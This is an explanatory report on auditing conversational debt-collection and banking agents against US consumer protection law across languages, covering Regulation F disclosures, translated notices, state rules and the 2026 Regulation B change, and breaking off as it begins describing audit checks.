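# Auditing conversational agents against consumer protection law across languages

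## The agents, the rules and what an audit is

A conversational agent is software that talks with customers by text or voice. Banks, lenders and debt collectors use them to answer questions about accounts, take complaints, chase missed payments and arrange repayment. Newer agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to continue the text they receive. United States law forbids companies to treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, whatever the language and whether a person or a program is talking. Debt collectors have further duties under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 (FDCPA). An audit tests whether an agent's conversations comply with these laws, and auditing across languages means checking whether a customer who speaks Spanish or Vietnamese gets the same lawful treatment as one who speaks English.

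### The customers and the calls

The US Census Bureau asks people whether they speak a language other than English at home and, if so, how well they speak English. Anyone aged five or over who answers "well", "not well" or "not at all", rather than "very well", has limited English proficiency (LEP), as defined in the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*. The measure is a self-rating of speech and leaves out reading, which matters when the text is a credit agreement.

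About 26 million people in the United States do not speak English "very well", according to *What We're Watching*, published in January 2025 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. Other counts are slightly higher. The Migration Policy Institute gives 27.7 million for 2023, more than half of them US citizens. For 2025, USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that 74.2 million people speak another language at home and that 63.1% of them speak English "very well", which leaves about 27.4 million who do not.

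Of the 74.2 million, 44.9 million speak Spanish, 3.8 million speak Chinese and 2.0 million speak Tagalog. But the size of a language group is a poor guide to how many of its members need service in that language. Among people who speak Hindi at home, 85.2% also speak English very well, compared with 44.4% of those who speak Vietnamese. An auditor who picks languages only by number of speakers could spend effort on customers who would have managed in English.

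It is harder to say how many of these customers now reach an AI agent. Businesses already use AI agents on their customer service lines, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Paying subscribers to Grok Bot, a consumer product, can also send their own agent to call a business and negotiate a bill, so some calls may be between two AI agents.

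Nutun, a South African collection and outsourcing firm, built a debt collection voice agent named Zoey. It made more than 1.8 million calls in May 2026 and collected almost R7 million, according to a company presentation reported in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026). Nutun expected about 90,000 call attempts and 230 hours of talk on the day of the presentation. That is an average of about nine seconds per attempt, so most attempts probably did not lead to a conversation. Nutun has clients in Britain and the United States and planned to deploy Zoey globally in November, according to *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

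### How an agent handles a conversation

A voice agent runs a loop once for each turn of the call. Suppose a customer answers a collection call in Spanish and says *esa deuda no es mía*, "that debt isn't mine".

Speech recognition comes first. When the software detects that the customer has stopped talking, a recognition model converts the sound into text. The model needs the right language, which it takes from an account setting or works out from the first seconds of speech. A wrong choice causes errors in every later step, and any single choice is partly wrong for a customer who mixes Spanish and English in one sentence. Small errors can also be serious. If the model drops the word *no* from the Spanish for "that debt is not mine", the text records an admission instead of a dispute.

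The text then goes to the language model, together with the conversation so far and the company's standing instructions. The instructions cover whom the agent speaks for, what it has to disclose, what it may offer and when it should hand the call to a person. They may also contain a script, meaning wording or an order of steps fixed in advance. A company may well write the instructions in English and use them for every language, so the model then has to apply an English instruction to a Spanish sentence. The model writes a new reply each time, so two customers who say the same thing may get different answers.

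Before replying, the model can use tools, which are programs that look up a balance, verify an identity, set up a payment plan or mark an account as disputed. The model writes a structured request, the company's systems carry it out, and the result comes back as text. The customer's language matters here too, because their words have to fit the right category in a menu that may be only in English, and a person with two surnames has to match a record that holds one. A tool failure can be invisible in the transcript. An agent may tell the customer in perfect Spanish that it has noted the dispute but never send the request, so an auditor needs the account record as well as the transcript.

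Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Amounts, dates and abbreviations are difficult because text such as "$1,450" has to be spoken correctly in the right language. A disclosure can be correct as text and still come out too fast or too garbled to follow. Some systems replace the chain with one model that turns sound directly into sound. Any transcript is then a by-product, so the auditor has to work from the recording.

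A chat agent works like a voice agent without speech recognition or speech synthesis. The model receives the customer's typed text directly, and the log shows exactly what each side wrote. The customer's language still affects the input through misspellings, missing accents and the habit of typing languages such as Hindi in Latin letters.

Older chatbots matched keywords to stored answers, so a compliance officer could read every possible reply before launch. The CFPB has described financial institutions moving from these rule-based systems to ones that use language models. It has also reported complaints about circular answers and inaccurate information, and warned that giving customers inaccurate information can break the law. Nobody can read every reply a language model might compose before launch, so compliance officers have to test the system instead.

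### The general bans: unfair, deceptive, abusive

Two federal statutes set the general standard. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) in most of the economy. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) in consumer finance. The 2010 Act also covers service providers, so it may apply to the vendor of an agent as well as the bank that uses it.

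An act is **unfair** if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The CFPB's *Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts or Practices*, a chapter of its manual for examiners dated March 2022, explains how to apply each part. Substantial injury usually involves money, and small losses to many people can qualify, so software that repeats one mistake over thousands of calls could cause it. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, though unreasonable harassment over a debt may be an exception. Whether consumers can reasonably avoid an injury depends on whether the practice hindered their decision, not on whether they could have chosen better.

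In the balancing of benefits, a company's argument that it could not serve customers in Tagalog at all without the agent looks weak. Under the manual, the benefits that count are those the injurious practice itself produces, and offering service in Tagalog is a different practice from quoting the wrong balance in Tagalog.

An act is **deceptive** if a representation or omission misleads or is likely to mislead the consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Examiners judge the net impression of the whole dealing rather than single sentences, so a true statement later in the call may not cure a false one near the start. They ask whether a disclosure is noticeable, presented understandably, placed where people would look or listen for it, and close to the claim it qualifies.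 An act can be deceptive without intent, so the software's lack of intent is not a defence.

When a practice affects or targets a particular group, the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission) judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The CFPB's manual adds that misleading a significant minority of the group can be enough to make a practice deceptive. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, so a loose translation can create liability if it introduces a false meaning.

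The United States Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024) defines an act as **abusive** if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. An act is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them.

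All three standards depend heavily on the facts, and according to the manual, a change in the facts could change the result. The rules for debt collectors are more specific.

### The rules for debt collectors

The statute, reproduced in the FTC's *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, defines a communication as conveying information about a debt "through any medium", which takes in a synthetic voice. Regulation F, the CFPB's implementing rule, fills in the details; the current text is in the eCFR's *Communications in connection with debt collection*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations. The main duties and bans that bear on a conversation are these:

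- **Contact.** Unless the collector knows otherwise, it has to treat times before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. at the consumer's location as inconvenient. It may not discuss the debt with most other people. More than seven calls within seven days about one debt, or a call within seven days after a conversation about it, creates a presumption of unlawful harassment. If the consumer refuses in writing to pay or asks in writing for contact to stop, it has to stop, with narrow exceptions.
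- **Required disclosures.** In the first communication the collector has to disclose that it is attempting to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In later ones it has to disclose that it is a debt collector. The disclosure has to be in the language of the rest of the communication. Electronic messages also need a simple way to opt out.
- **Notice of the debt.** Within five days of first contact, unless that contact already contained the information, the collector has to send a written notice of the amount, the creditor and the right to dispute the debt within thirty days. A written dispute in that time halts collection until the collector sends verification.
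- **False statements and threats.** The collector may not misstate the amount or legal status of a debt, pose as a lawyer or a government body, or threaten a step that it cannot lawfully take or does not intend to take. It may threaten arrest or the seizure of wages only if the action is lawful and the collector or creditor really intends it.
- **Unauthorised amounts.** It may collect no interest, fee or charge that neither the original agreement nor the law allows.

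When the Spanish-speaking customer tells the agent that the debt is not hers, this does not trigger the halt in collection, because the statute requires a written dispute. But a separate provision forbids passing on credit information about a disputed debt without mentioning the dispute, and its text does not require the dispute to be in writing. The agent's failure to record what she said can therefore lead to a violation weeks later, in a different system.

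The FDCPA does not cover many of the companies that collect debts. It applies to businesses whose principal purpose is collecting debts and those that regularly collect debts owed to someone else, and only when the debt arose from personal, family or household spending. A bank that calls its own cardholders in its own name is not a debt collector under the Act, so the general bans are the main federal limit on what its agent may say. If the bank passes the account to a collection agency, the agency's agent must follow everything on the list above, even if it uses identical software.

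FTC staff have warned creditors that the Act covers them if they collect under another name that suggests a third party is involved, so the name a company gives its voice agent could affect whether it is covered. The Act generally does not cover a servicer that took over an account before default or, under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation F, a company that buys defaulted debts, collects only for itself and has some other principal business.

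### Who enforces the rules

| Enforcer | Law | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | UDAAP, FDCPA, Regulation F | Examinations, rules and enforcement cases against banks, non-bank lenders, collectors and service providers within its jurisdiction |
| FTC | UDAP, FDCPA | Investigations and lawsuits, mainly against companies that are not banks |
| Federal bank regulators | UDAP and consumer finance law | Examinations of banks and orders against them |
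| States | Their own UDAP and collection laws; also the 2010 Act | Lawsuits by attorneys general, licensing, state examinations |
| Private plaintiffs | FDCPA and many state laws | Individual and class actions |

Under the FDCPA, a consumer who wins can recover actual damages, up to $1,000 more at the court's discretion, and legal costs. In a class action, the additional sum for members other than the named plaintiffs cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. The federal UDAP and UDAAP bans do not let consumers sue, so a customer misled by a bank's own agent has to rely on a public agency or state law.

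The most specialised of those agencies, the CFPB, has scaled back its work. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a review that Congress's audit office published on December 1, 2026, found that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases under new priorities. It has since started one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year before. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and it stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states. The duties remain in force, and more of their enforcement now probably falls to states and private plaintiffs. The CFPB noted in January 2025 that attorneys general in Minnesota, Texas and Arkansas were already acting against companies that exploited customers' limited English.

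### What an audit is

An audit of a conversational agent is a planned investigation of whether one agent, as a company has set it up, meets a stated list of legal duties. The auditor turns each duty into checks, which are pass-or-fail questions about a conversation, and applies them to conversations held for the audit or taken from records. The audit produces a violation rate for each check in each language, and the recordings, transcripts and account records that let someone else verify it. The auditor may work for the company, an outside firm or a public body.

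A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. It can show that one model handles Vietnamese better than another, which is useful when choosing a supplier. But a company's instructions, tools and speech software all change how the finished agent behaves, and few benchmark tasks correspond to a legal duty. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular collector's agent gives the disclosures the law requires.

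Live monitoring is the continuous review of real calls, by staff or by software. It catches problems that no test designer thought of, sometimes early enough to help the customer. But it covers only the calls that customers happen to make. If three Vietnamese speakers dispute a debt in a month, monitoring yields three examples. Those callers may also have different debts and questions from the English speakers, which makes it harder to compare how the agent treats the two groups. An auditor, by contrast, can stage the same dispute a hundred times in each language.

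An examination is a supervisor's review of a firm's records, systems and conduct, backed by legal authority to demand access. It covers policies, training, complaints and vendor contracts, and the agent's conversations may be only a small part of it. Unlike a private auditor, an examiner can require the firm to correct the problems found.

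## What the law requires when the conversation is not in English

United States consumer law imposes three separate duties related to language. A company may have to offer service in a particular language. Once it uses a language, what it says in that language must be lawful. It may also have to treat customers equally regardless of the language they speak.

A company can meet one duty and break another. A debt collector that offers no service in Tagalog probably breaks no federal rule by telling a Tagalog speaker so in English. The same collector breaks Regulation F if its agent conducts a call in Spanish but gives the required disclosure in English. A lender whose agent speaks faultless Spanish may still discriminate if the agent offers hardship plans only to people who call in English.

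### Whether a company has to offer the language

No general federal rule requires a private lender or debt collector to serve customers in any language but English. Federal policy has relied on encouragement instead. The CFPB's January 2021 *Statement Regarding the Provision of Financial Products and Services to Consumers* urges financial institutions to better serve people with limited English proficiency (LEP). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), it contains principles for institutions to consider and guidelines for applying them.

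The version in the Federal Register, CFPB (2021), defines limited English proficiency (LEP) as a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand English. This is broader than the Census measure, which covers only speaking. A customer who speaks English easily on the phone but cannot read an English repayment agreement has LEP under the CFPB's definition but may not under the Census measure.

The CFPB's 2021 statement still appears to be in place. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, but the list in the Federal Register (2025) does not include the statement. In January 2026, the CFPB and the Department of Justice withdrew a separate joint statement from 2023, which concerned lenders' policies on immigration and citizenship status (CFPB and DOJ, 2026). The CFPB's web page for the 2021 statement carried no withdrawal notice in June 2026, although the agency has archived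 the post that announced it, *Bureau takes additional steps to foster an inclusive financial system*.

A company would be unwise to rely on the statement. In the May 2025 notice, the CFPB called guidance generally non-binding and said it would issue more only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance. It was still reviewing its other guidance at the time, so a document's absence from the withdrawal list did not mean the CFPB had decided to keep it. The 67 withdrawn documents also included some closer to the daily work of a collection agent, such as a 2013 bulletin on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in collecting consumer debts. Withdrawing a bulletin does not change the statute it explained, so the ban on deception still applies in Spanish.

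States and cities can go further. Section 1632 of the California Civil Code applies when a business negotiates certain contracts primarily in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean, whether aloud or in writing. These contracts include consumer loans not secured by real estate. The business must give the customer a translation of every term and condition in the contract before the customer signs. If it doesn't, the customer can rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and undoing its effects.

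California lets lenders choose whether to negotiate in Vietnamese, but a lender that does must give the customer a translation of the contract. A chat agent that discusses the terms of a personal loan in Vietnamese could trigger this duty even if the lender had planned to offer loans only in English. The duty extends to later documents that substantially change what the parties owe each other, so a repayment plan that the agent negotiates in Korean may need a translation too. The duty does not apply when customers bring their own interpreter. An interpreter the business supplies does not qualify for this exception, and a company would have trouble arguing that its own software does.

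New York City regulates debt collectors' use of language more directly. Its current rules took effect on June 27, 2020, after the city had examined language access at collection firms. Collectors must tell consumers about any language services they provide, in the initial collection notice and on their public websites, according to the trade publication insideARM (2020). They must also ask consumers which language they prefer, and agencies with a city licence must keep records of the answers, as JD Supra reports. An auditor can use these records to compare the language a customer asked for with the language the agent used, although the rules do not require collectors to provide service in Spanish.

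The city has adopted a broader set of rules that has yet to start. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2026), from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists more flexibility to communicate in languages other than English among its changes. Under the new text, according to the law firm Kaufman Dolowich (2026), collectors have to:

- provide flexibility for a consumer to communicate in a language other than English;
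- state in any validation notice, the written notice of the debt, which language services are available;
- keep a record of the consumer's language preference.

The word "flexibility" defines the legal duty only loosely. An English-only agent may meet that duty by transferring the call to an interpreter or offering a call back from one, but a flat refusal looks risky.

The new rules were due to start on September 1, 2026. Orrick's *New York City releases debt collection rule FAQs* (2026) reported that the city moved the date to January 1, 2027 in August. The department had already postponed an earlier version three times, the last time indefinitely, so the date is worth checking again before basing an audit on it.

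New York City's rules also cover original creditors once they begin debt collection procedures. A bank collecting from its own cardholders in its own name is therefore subject to the city's rules, though not to the FDCPA. Industry representatives asked for an exemption, but the department declined, noting that its rules had long covered these companies.

Language can affect how quickly a collector reaches the limits on contact. The new rules allow three communications per account within seven days, counting nearly all media, while the existing rules allow two a week per consumer. If a collector makes a call and learns only that the customer speaks Mandarin, that call may still count as one of the three.

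### Speaking lawfully in the language the agent uses

The most exact rule for debt collectors is section 1006.18(e)(4) of Regulation F. A collector must make its required disclosures in the same language or languages as the rest of the communication, and any translation must be "complete and accurate". The duty depends on the language of the conversation, not on the customer's native language or the language of the original contract.

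In a first communication, the agent must disclose that it is trying to collect a debt and that any information it obtains will be used for that purpose. A Spanish-speaking agent might say *esta llamada es un intento de cobrar una deuda, y usaremos la información que obtengamos para ese fin*. If it stops after *deuda*, the translation is incomplete because the customer isn't told how the company will use her answers. If it says *llamamos por un asunto de su cuenta* ("we are calling about a matter with your account"), the translation is fluent but inaccurate because it hides the debt.

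The rule does not define "complete" or "accurate". A sensible reading is that the customer should receive the same information as an English speaker would, with nothing missing and no meaning added. Word-for-word translation can hardly be the standard, since a literal version may be harder to understand than a natural one. A bilingual lawyer can check whether one fixed sentence gives the same information without much trouble, but this is harder to check when an agent composes the sentence afresh on each call.

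If the first communication is a phone call, the collector has to repeat the disclosure in its first written communication. The language rule applies to each communication separately, so a Spanish call followed by a letter entirely in English appears to comply. This is awkward for the customer, who hears about the debt in Spanish but receives an English document explaining her right to dispute it.

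#### Translated notices

Section 1006.34(e) allows a collector to send the validation notice in any language, again provided the translation is complete and accurate. The consumer must also receive the English notice, in the same communication or an earlier one. Translation is voluntary, with one exception for Spanish.

A collector may include instructions in Spanish on the English notice for requesting a Spanish copy. It may also add a box beside the words *Quiero este formulario en español* ("I want this form in Spanish"). If it includes either and the consumer asks for a Spanish notice, it has to send a complete and accurate one. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.34*, part of its official commentary, adds that the instructions can tell consumers to ask by telephone or email, if the collector accepts requests that way.

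A voice agent may therefore receive a request for a Spanish notice that the collector is legally bound to fulfil. The agent has to recognise the request however the customer words it and pass it to a system that holds one. If the agent agrees in Spanish but the collector sends another English letter, that breaks the rule. But the collector can avoid the duty by leaving the invitation off, and the regulation has no equivalent invitation for speakers of Chinese or Vietnamese.

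These notices must explain that only a dispute in writing halts collection. If a translation omits "in writing", a consumer could dispute the debt by phone instead, and collection would continue.

Regulation F also lets a collector give the validation information aloud during the first communication, in place of a notice. The information must be "readily understandable" and spoken loudly and slowly enough for the consumer to hear and comprehend it. The provision on translated notices covers only written and electronic notices. Still, a long list of amounts and deadlines in English is hardly understandable to someone the agent has just addressed in Spanish because she needed it.

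#### Advertising and sales talk

The FTC has its own rule on language, section 14.9 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It dates from 1973, when the agency decided that a disclosure had to be in the language "principally used" in an advertisement. Some companies took this to mean the language with the most words, so they gave the disclosure in English when an advertisement aimed at Spanish speakers had more English words than Spanish ones.

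The FTC's *Amended Enforcement Policy Statement Concerning Clear and Conspicuous Disclosure* (1998) ended that reading. A disclosure in a newspaper or other publication that is not in English must now be in the publication's predominant language. Elsewhere, it must be in the language of the target audience, which is ordinarily the main language of the advertisement or sales material. The advertising lawyers on BakerHostetler's podcast *Lost in Translation* (2026) treated the FTC's requirements as current in June 2026, and the FTC's *16 CFR Part 14* still listed the section that August.

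The section applies only where another rule, order or guide already requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, and only to advertisements and sales material. A call about a late payment is neither, but if the agent uses it to promote a consolidation loan, part of the conversation may become sales material. The FTC's rejection of word-counting is useful there, because product names, fee labels and legal terms often stay in English even when the customer and the agent are plainly speaking Spanish.

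#### What the general bans add

Regulation F usually doesn't cover a bank's own agent, and the advertising rule doesn't cover ordinary account service. The general ban on deception covers much of what these rules leave out. Regulators judge deception from the viewpoint of the group addressed, so an agent that speaks Spanish has to be clear to Spanish speakers, some of whom know little English.

Suppose the agent tells a customer in Spanish that the bank will waive a late fee, then reads out in English that the waiver depends on three payments in a row. A customer who knows little English would understand the promise but not the condition, so the bank could not safely rely on the English condition to correct the Spanish promise.

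The same ban may apply when a company sells in one language and services in another. The general rules do not require a lender that advertises in Spanish to answer complaints in Spanish. But if the lender suggests during a Spanish sales conversation that service will continue in Spanish, it may have misled the customer about something that mattered to her choice. If it also knows that borrowers with limited English do not understand a fee, and profits from their confusion, the ban on abusive practices may apply too.

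### Treating language groups alike

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, national origin, sex and age, but not language. To bring a claim under the Act, a Vietnamese speaker who receives worse service therefore has to connect language with national origin or another protected characteristic.

The CFPB applies the Act through Regulation B. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* applies the general ban to all dealings between a creditor and an applicant, including how accounts are administered and how overdue ones are treated. The ban covers a lender's service agent and its collection agent as well as the software that takes loan applications. It may not cover an outside collection agency, because the commentary defines creditors as those who take part in the credit decision.

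Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. **Disparate impact** means applying a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others, when the practice serves no legitimate business need or a less harmful one could meet that need.

A lender that tells its agent to mention hardship plans only in English, because it wants fewer Latino borrowers to use them, is engaging in disparate treatment. If a lender gives the agent one instruction for all customers and the underlying model omits the hardship plan more often in Vietnamese, the natural complaint would be disparate impact, because the lender intended no difference.

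#### The change of July 2026

Until July 21, 2026, Regulation B recognised both forms. In a rule issued on April 22, the CFPB removed disparate impact, which the regulation called the "effects test", and declared that the Act does not provide for it. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and were designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming people on that basis. Language could be such a proxy, but a plaintiff would have to show that the lender used it as one.

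The commentary may still help customers because it states that disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". One of its examples is a creditor that gives more comprehensive information to men than to similarly situated women. A lender that deliberately gives its Spanish agent a shorter list of repayment options, even if only to save on translation, could be covered by this rule. But whether that choice counts as treatment on the basis of national origin is debatable, and the lender would offer cost as its legitimate reason.

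The CFPB itself is unlikely to test the point. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency's spring 2026 report to Congress described its fair lending work as a search for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which a model seldom produces when it omits a sentence in Vietnamese.

The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the ban now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate and no longer includes statements that merely create a negative impression. The reference to "acts or practices" is also gone. An agent that sends every Spanish-speaking applicant round a loop of unanswered questions may discourage them without making any statement that the ban covers. Interview scripts that discourage applications on a protected ground remain unlawful, and an agent's standing instructions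 could well qualify as such a script.

#### Objections to the change

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, gives a detailed legal critique in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

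NCLC's main argument rests on the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under employment law, and NCLC argues that Congress modelled ECOA on that approach. The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977. Federal agencies jointly endorsed disparate impact claims in 1994, and Congress amended ECOA several times without removing them.

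The CFPB replies that the regulation has to match the statute, however long people have relied on another reading. Both sides can use the test from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing. Under that test, a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and if that reading suits the law's purpose. The dispute is therefore largely about whether "on the basis of" refers to consequences. The long history favours NCLC. But Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that ECOA lacks the wording that typically supports disparate impact, and says the current Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

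The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on May 27, 2026 to have the rule set aside. They did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, so it remains in effect. Written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

#### What survives elsewhere

The change does not alter the Fair Housing Act or bind the states. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Act over mortgages and other home-related credit. An agent that handles mortgage arrears therefore carries a legal risk that an otherwise identical agent for credit cards may not. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation, but NCLC notes that the right to sue rests on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

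For cards, car loans and personal loans, state law matters more. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, some of which protect more groups than ECOA does. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A national lender cannot easily run an agent to one standard in New York and another in Texas, so the strictest state's law may in practice set the agent's standard nationwide.

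Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA itself, since courts no longer have to defer to agencies on what a statute means. But the Act protects creditors from civil liability for what they do in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB interpretation, an obstacle that NCLC does not discuss. A lender that followed the 2026 commentary may therefore have a defence even if a court later decides the commentary was wrong.

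A language gap in an audit is therefore weak evidence of a Regulation B violation, but it may be much stronger evidence under a state statute. The gap can also lead to violations that don't involve discrimination. If an agent quotes the wrong balance to one Vietnamese-speaking caller in ten, the violation is the false balance, and no one has to prove anything about national origin.

### Hard cases

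These rules are easiest to apply when a whole conversation takes place in one language that the company chose in advance. Conversational agents often depart from that pattern, because a model can switch languages mid-sentence and may do so without being asked.

#### The call changes language midway

A collection call opens in English and the agent gives the disclosure. The customer then asks for Spanish, and the rest of the call is in Spanish. The whole call is probably one communication, and Regulation F refers to a communication's "language or languages", so the collector apparently owes the disclosure in Spanish as well as English.

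The regulation sets no deadline within the call for the Spanish version of the warning about how the collector will use the customer's information. Giving it right after the switch to Spanish is safest, because the customer may hang up at any moment and the warning does little good after she has named her employer.

It is less clear how much of a language an agent has to use before it must give the disclosure in that language, for example if it says *buenos días* and carries on in English. The rules on notices offer a hint. A collector that uses the CFPB's model form can add the Spanish invitation and keep its safe harbour, meaning that the form still satisfies the rules on what the notice must contain, including the debt collection disclosure. A line or two of Spanish on a form therefore seems not to require a Spanish disclosure.

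A court might not extend that reasoning from a printed form to a phone call. Any threshold is also arbitrary when customers mix Spanish and English in every sentence. A cautious auditor could expect the disclosure in each language the agent used to convey information about the debt, ignoring greetings and courtesies.

The text also leaves open whose language matters. If the customer speaks Spanish throughout and the agent answers only in English, an English disclosure matches the agent's speech, but the customer's Spanish is arguably part of the communication too. Even if only the agent's language counts, the collector has a problem under the ban on deception, because its agent kept talking to someone whose answers showed that she might not understand.

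If a collector ends a call and rings back in Spanish within seven days of the conversation, the second call can be presumed to be harassment. Regulation F excludes calls to which the person has directly consented, for up to seven days after the consent. Before ending the first call, the agent should therefore ask, in words the customer understands, whether the collector may call back, and record the answer.

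#### An English disclosure inside a Spanish call

A company might play a recorded English disclosure before its agent joins the line, so that the wording is always complete. If the agent then speaks Spanish, the recording does not satisfy section 1006.18(e)(4), however clear it is. A Spanish recording would solve the problem for calls that stay in Spanish. Playing both versions at the start would cover a later switch between the two languages, but it would make the opening longer and more tedious.

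The result is less certain when a bank collects its own debts. Regulation F does not apply, and there may be no federal rule requiring that disclosure. An auditor would have to ask whether the English passage qualified or corrected something the agent had said in Spanish. An English sentence that repeats what the customer already heard in Spanish does little harm, but if the agent mentions a fee only in English, the customer may have agreed to a payment without knowing its cost.

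A company that applies one test to both agents will therefore misjudge one of them. It can hold the bank's agent to the stricter standard, but its report should then distinguish breaches of company policy from breaches of law.

#### The agent understands a language nobody approved

A debt collector might approve its chat agent for only English and Spanish. If a customer types in Tagalog, the agent may still reply in fluent Tagalog. The collector had no federal duty to offer Tagalog, but Regulation F applies to the language the agent uses, whether or not the collector approved it. The collector now owes a complete and accurate Tagalog disclosure, which nobody at the company has written or checked. If the same thing happened during a loan negotiation in California, the company could also owe a translation of the contract.

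If the company instructs the agent to answer only in English, that settles the language of the disclosure, but the company still cannot ignore what the customer wrote. A consumer's written request to end contact normally binds a collector, and Regulation F does not require the request to be in English. A typed message in Tagalog arguably counts, and a collector whose software correctly interpreted it would struggle to argue that it had received no request.

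Several other duties depend on what the collector knows or should know. A collector may not call at a time that it knows or should know is inconvenient. In most cases, it also may not contact a consumer directly once it knows that a lawyer represents her on the debt and can readily find the lawyer's name and address. A human collector who speaks no Tagalog could plausibly say that she did not understand a consumer's message in that language, but a company would have a much weaker defense if its language model had translated the message, used it to choose a reply and stored it in a log. Regulation F does not expressly address this situation, so the question remains open, but a firm would be prudent to act on requests in every language its agent can read.

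A refusal such as "I can only help you in English" is useful to a Tagalog speaker only if it is in Tagalog. By analogy with the Spanish invitation on an English notice, that one line probably does not oblige the collector to give the disclosure in Tagalog. If the agent also states the balance and the due date in Tagalog, the collector probably does have to give the disclosure in Tagalog.

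## Turning a legal duty into a check on a conversation

To count violations, an auditor breaks each legal duty into pass-or-fail checks and decides in advance when each check applies and what evidence will settle it. Otherwise, two reviewers who hear the same call and know only that the agent must not mislead anyone could easily disagree about whether it complied.

The violation rate depends on which calls the check applies to. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 calls in Spanish, customers dispute the debt in 40 of them, and the agent misses 10 of those disputes. If the auditor counts the other 960 calls as passes, the violation rate is 1%. The rate among the 40 disputed calls is 25%, which is more useful.

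### Five kinds of check

#### A required statement

The auditor splits the statement into its parts and checks for each one in the language of the call. The first-call disclosure has two parts: the attempt to collect a debt and the use of the customer's information. The agent can choose its own words, but a reference version helps reviewers agree. The CFPB's official Spanish translation of its model debt notice includes this disclosure, and collectors who use the translation have a safe harbour on completeness and accuracy, according to Orrick's *CFPB releases Spanish-language model validation notice for debt collectors* (2021). The safe harbour covers the notice, so an agent that speaks the same sentence has good evidence of accuracy but no guaranteed protection.

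The CFPB's *Comment for 1006.18* confirms that a call partly in English and partly in Spanish needs the disclosure in both languages. The check therefore has to run once per language. The duty also applies when the customer calls first, so an auditor who stages only outgoing calls will miss some cases.

#### Steps in the right order

This check compares when one step finished with when the next began. In debt collection, the important check is that the agent confirms who is on the line before mentioning the debt, which should be kept from other people. People often answer the phone in Spanish with *sí, dígame* ("yes, go ahead"). An agent that treats this *sí* as confirmation of the customer's name has not yet confirmed who is on the line.

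#### A forbidden statement

The reviewer has to search everything the agent said, because one sentence can break the law. The words alone often don't show whether a sentence is legal. Whether an agent may say "we will sue you" depends on the creditor's plans and on the age of the debt, because Regulation F bans even threatening a lawsuit once the time limit for suing has passed. The reviewer therefore needs evidence of both as well as the recording.

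#### A dispute or request

The agent has to recognise what the customer wants, and the company then has to act on it. Customers seldom use legal terms. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1006.6*, a customer can stop a debt collector from contacting them at a certain time without calling that time "inconvenient". Saying "I am busy" or "I cannot talk now" may be enough, depending on the facts, and the collector may ask follow-up questions. Telling the collector to "stop calling" is enough to bar further phone calls.

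Test phrases should therefore mix official and everyday language. In their Spanish leaflets, the CFPB describes a debt as *en disputa* ("in dispute") and the FTC uses *cuestionar la deuda* ("questioning the debt"), but a customer is at least as likely to say *eso ya lo pagué* ("I already paid that").

The right action depends on the channel and the place. A dispute typed into a chat may halt collection when a spoken one would not, because under the CFPB's *Comment for 1006.38*, a dispute counts as written if it arrives through an electronic medium that the collector accepts for communications from consumers. In New York City, according to NYC DCWP's Spanish list of debtors' rights, collectors have 60 days to document a disputed debt or admit that they cannot verify it, and they may not collect until documents confirm the debt.

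#### The overall impression

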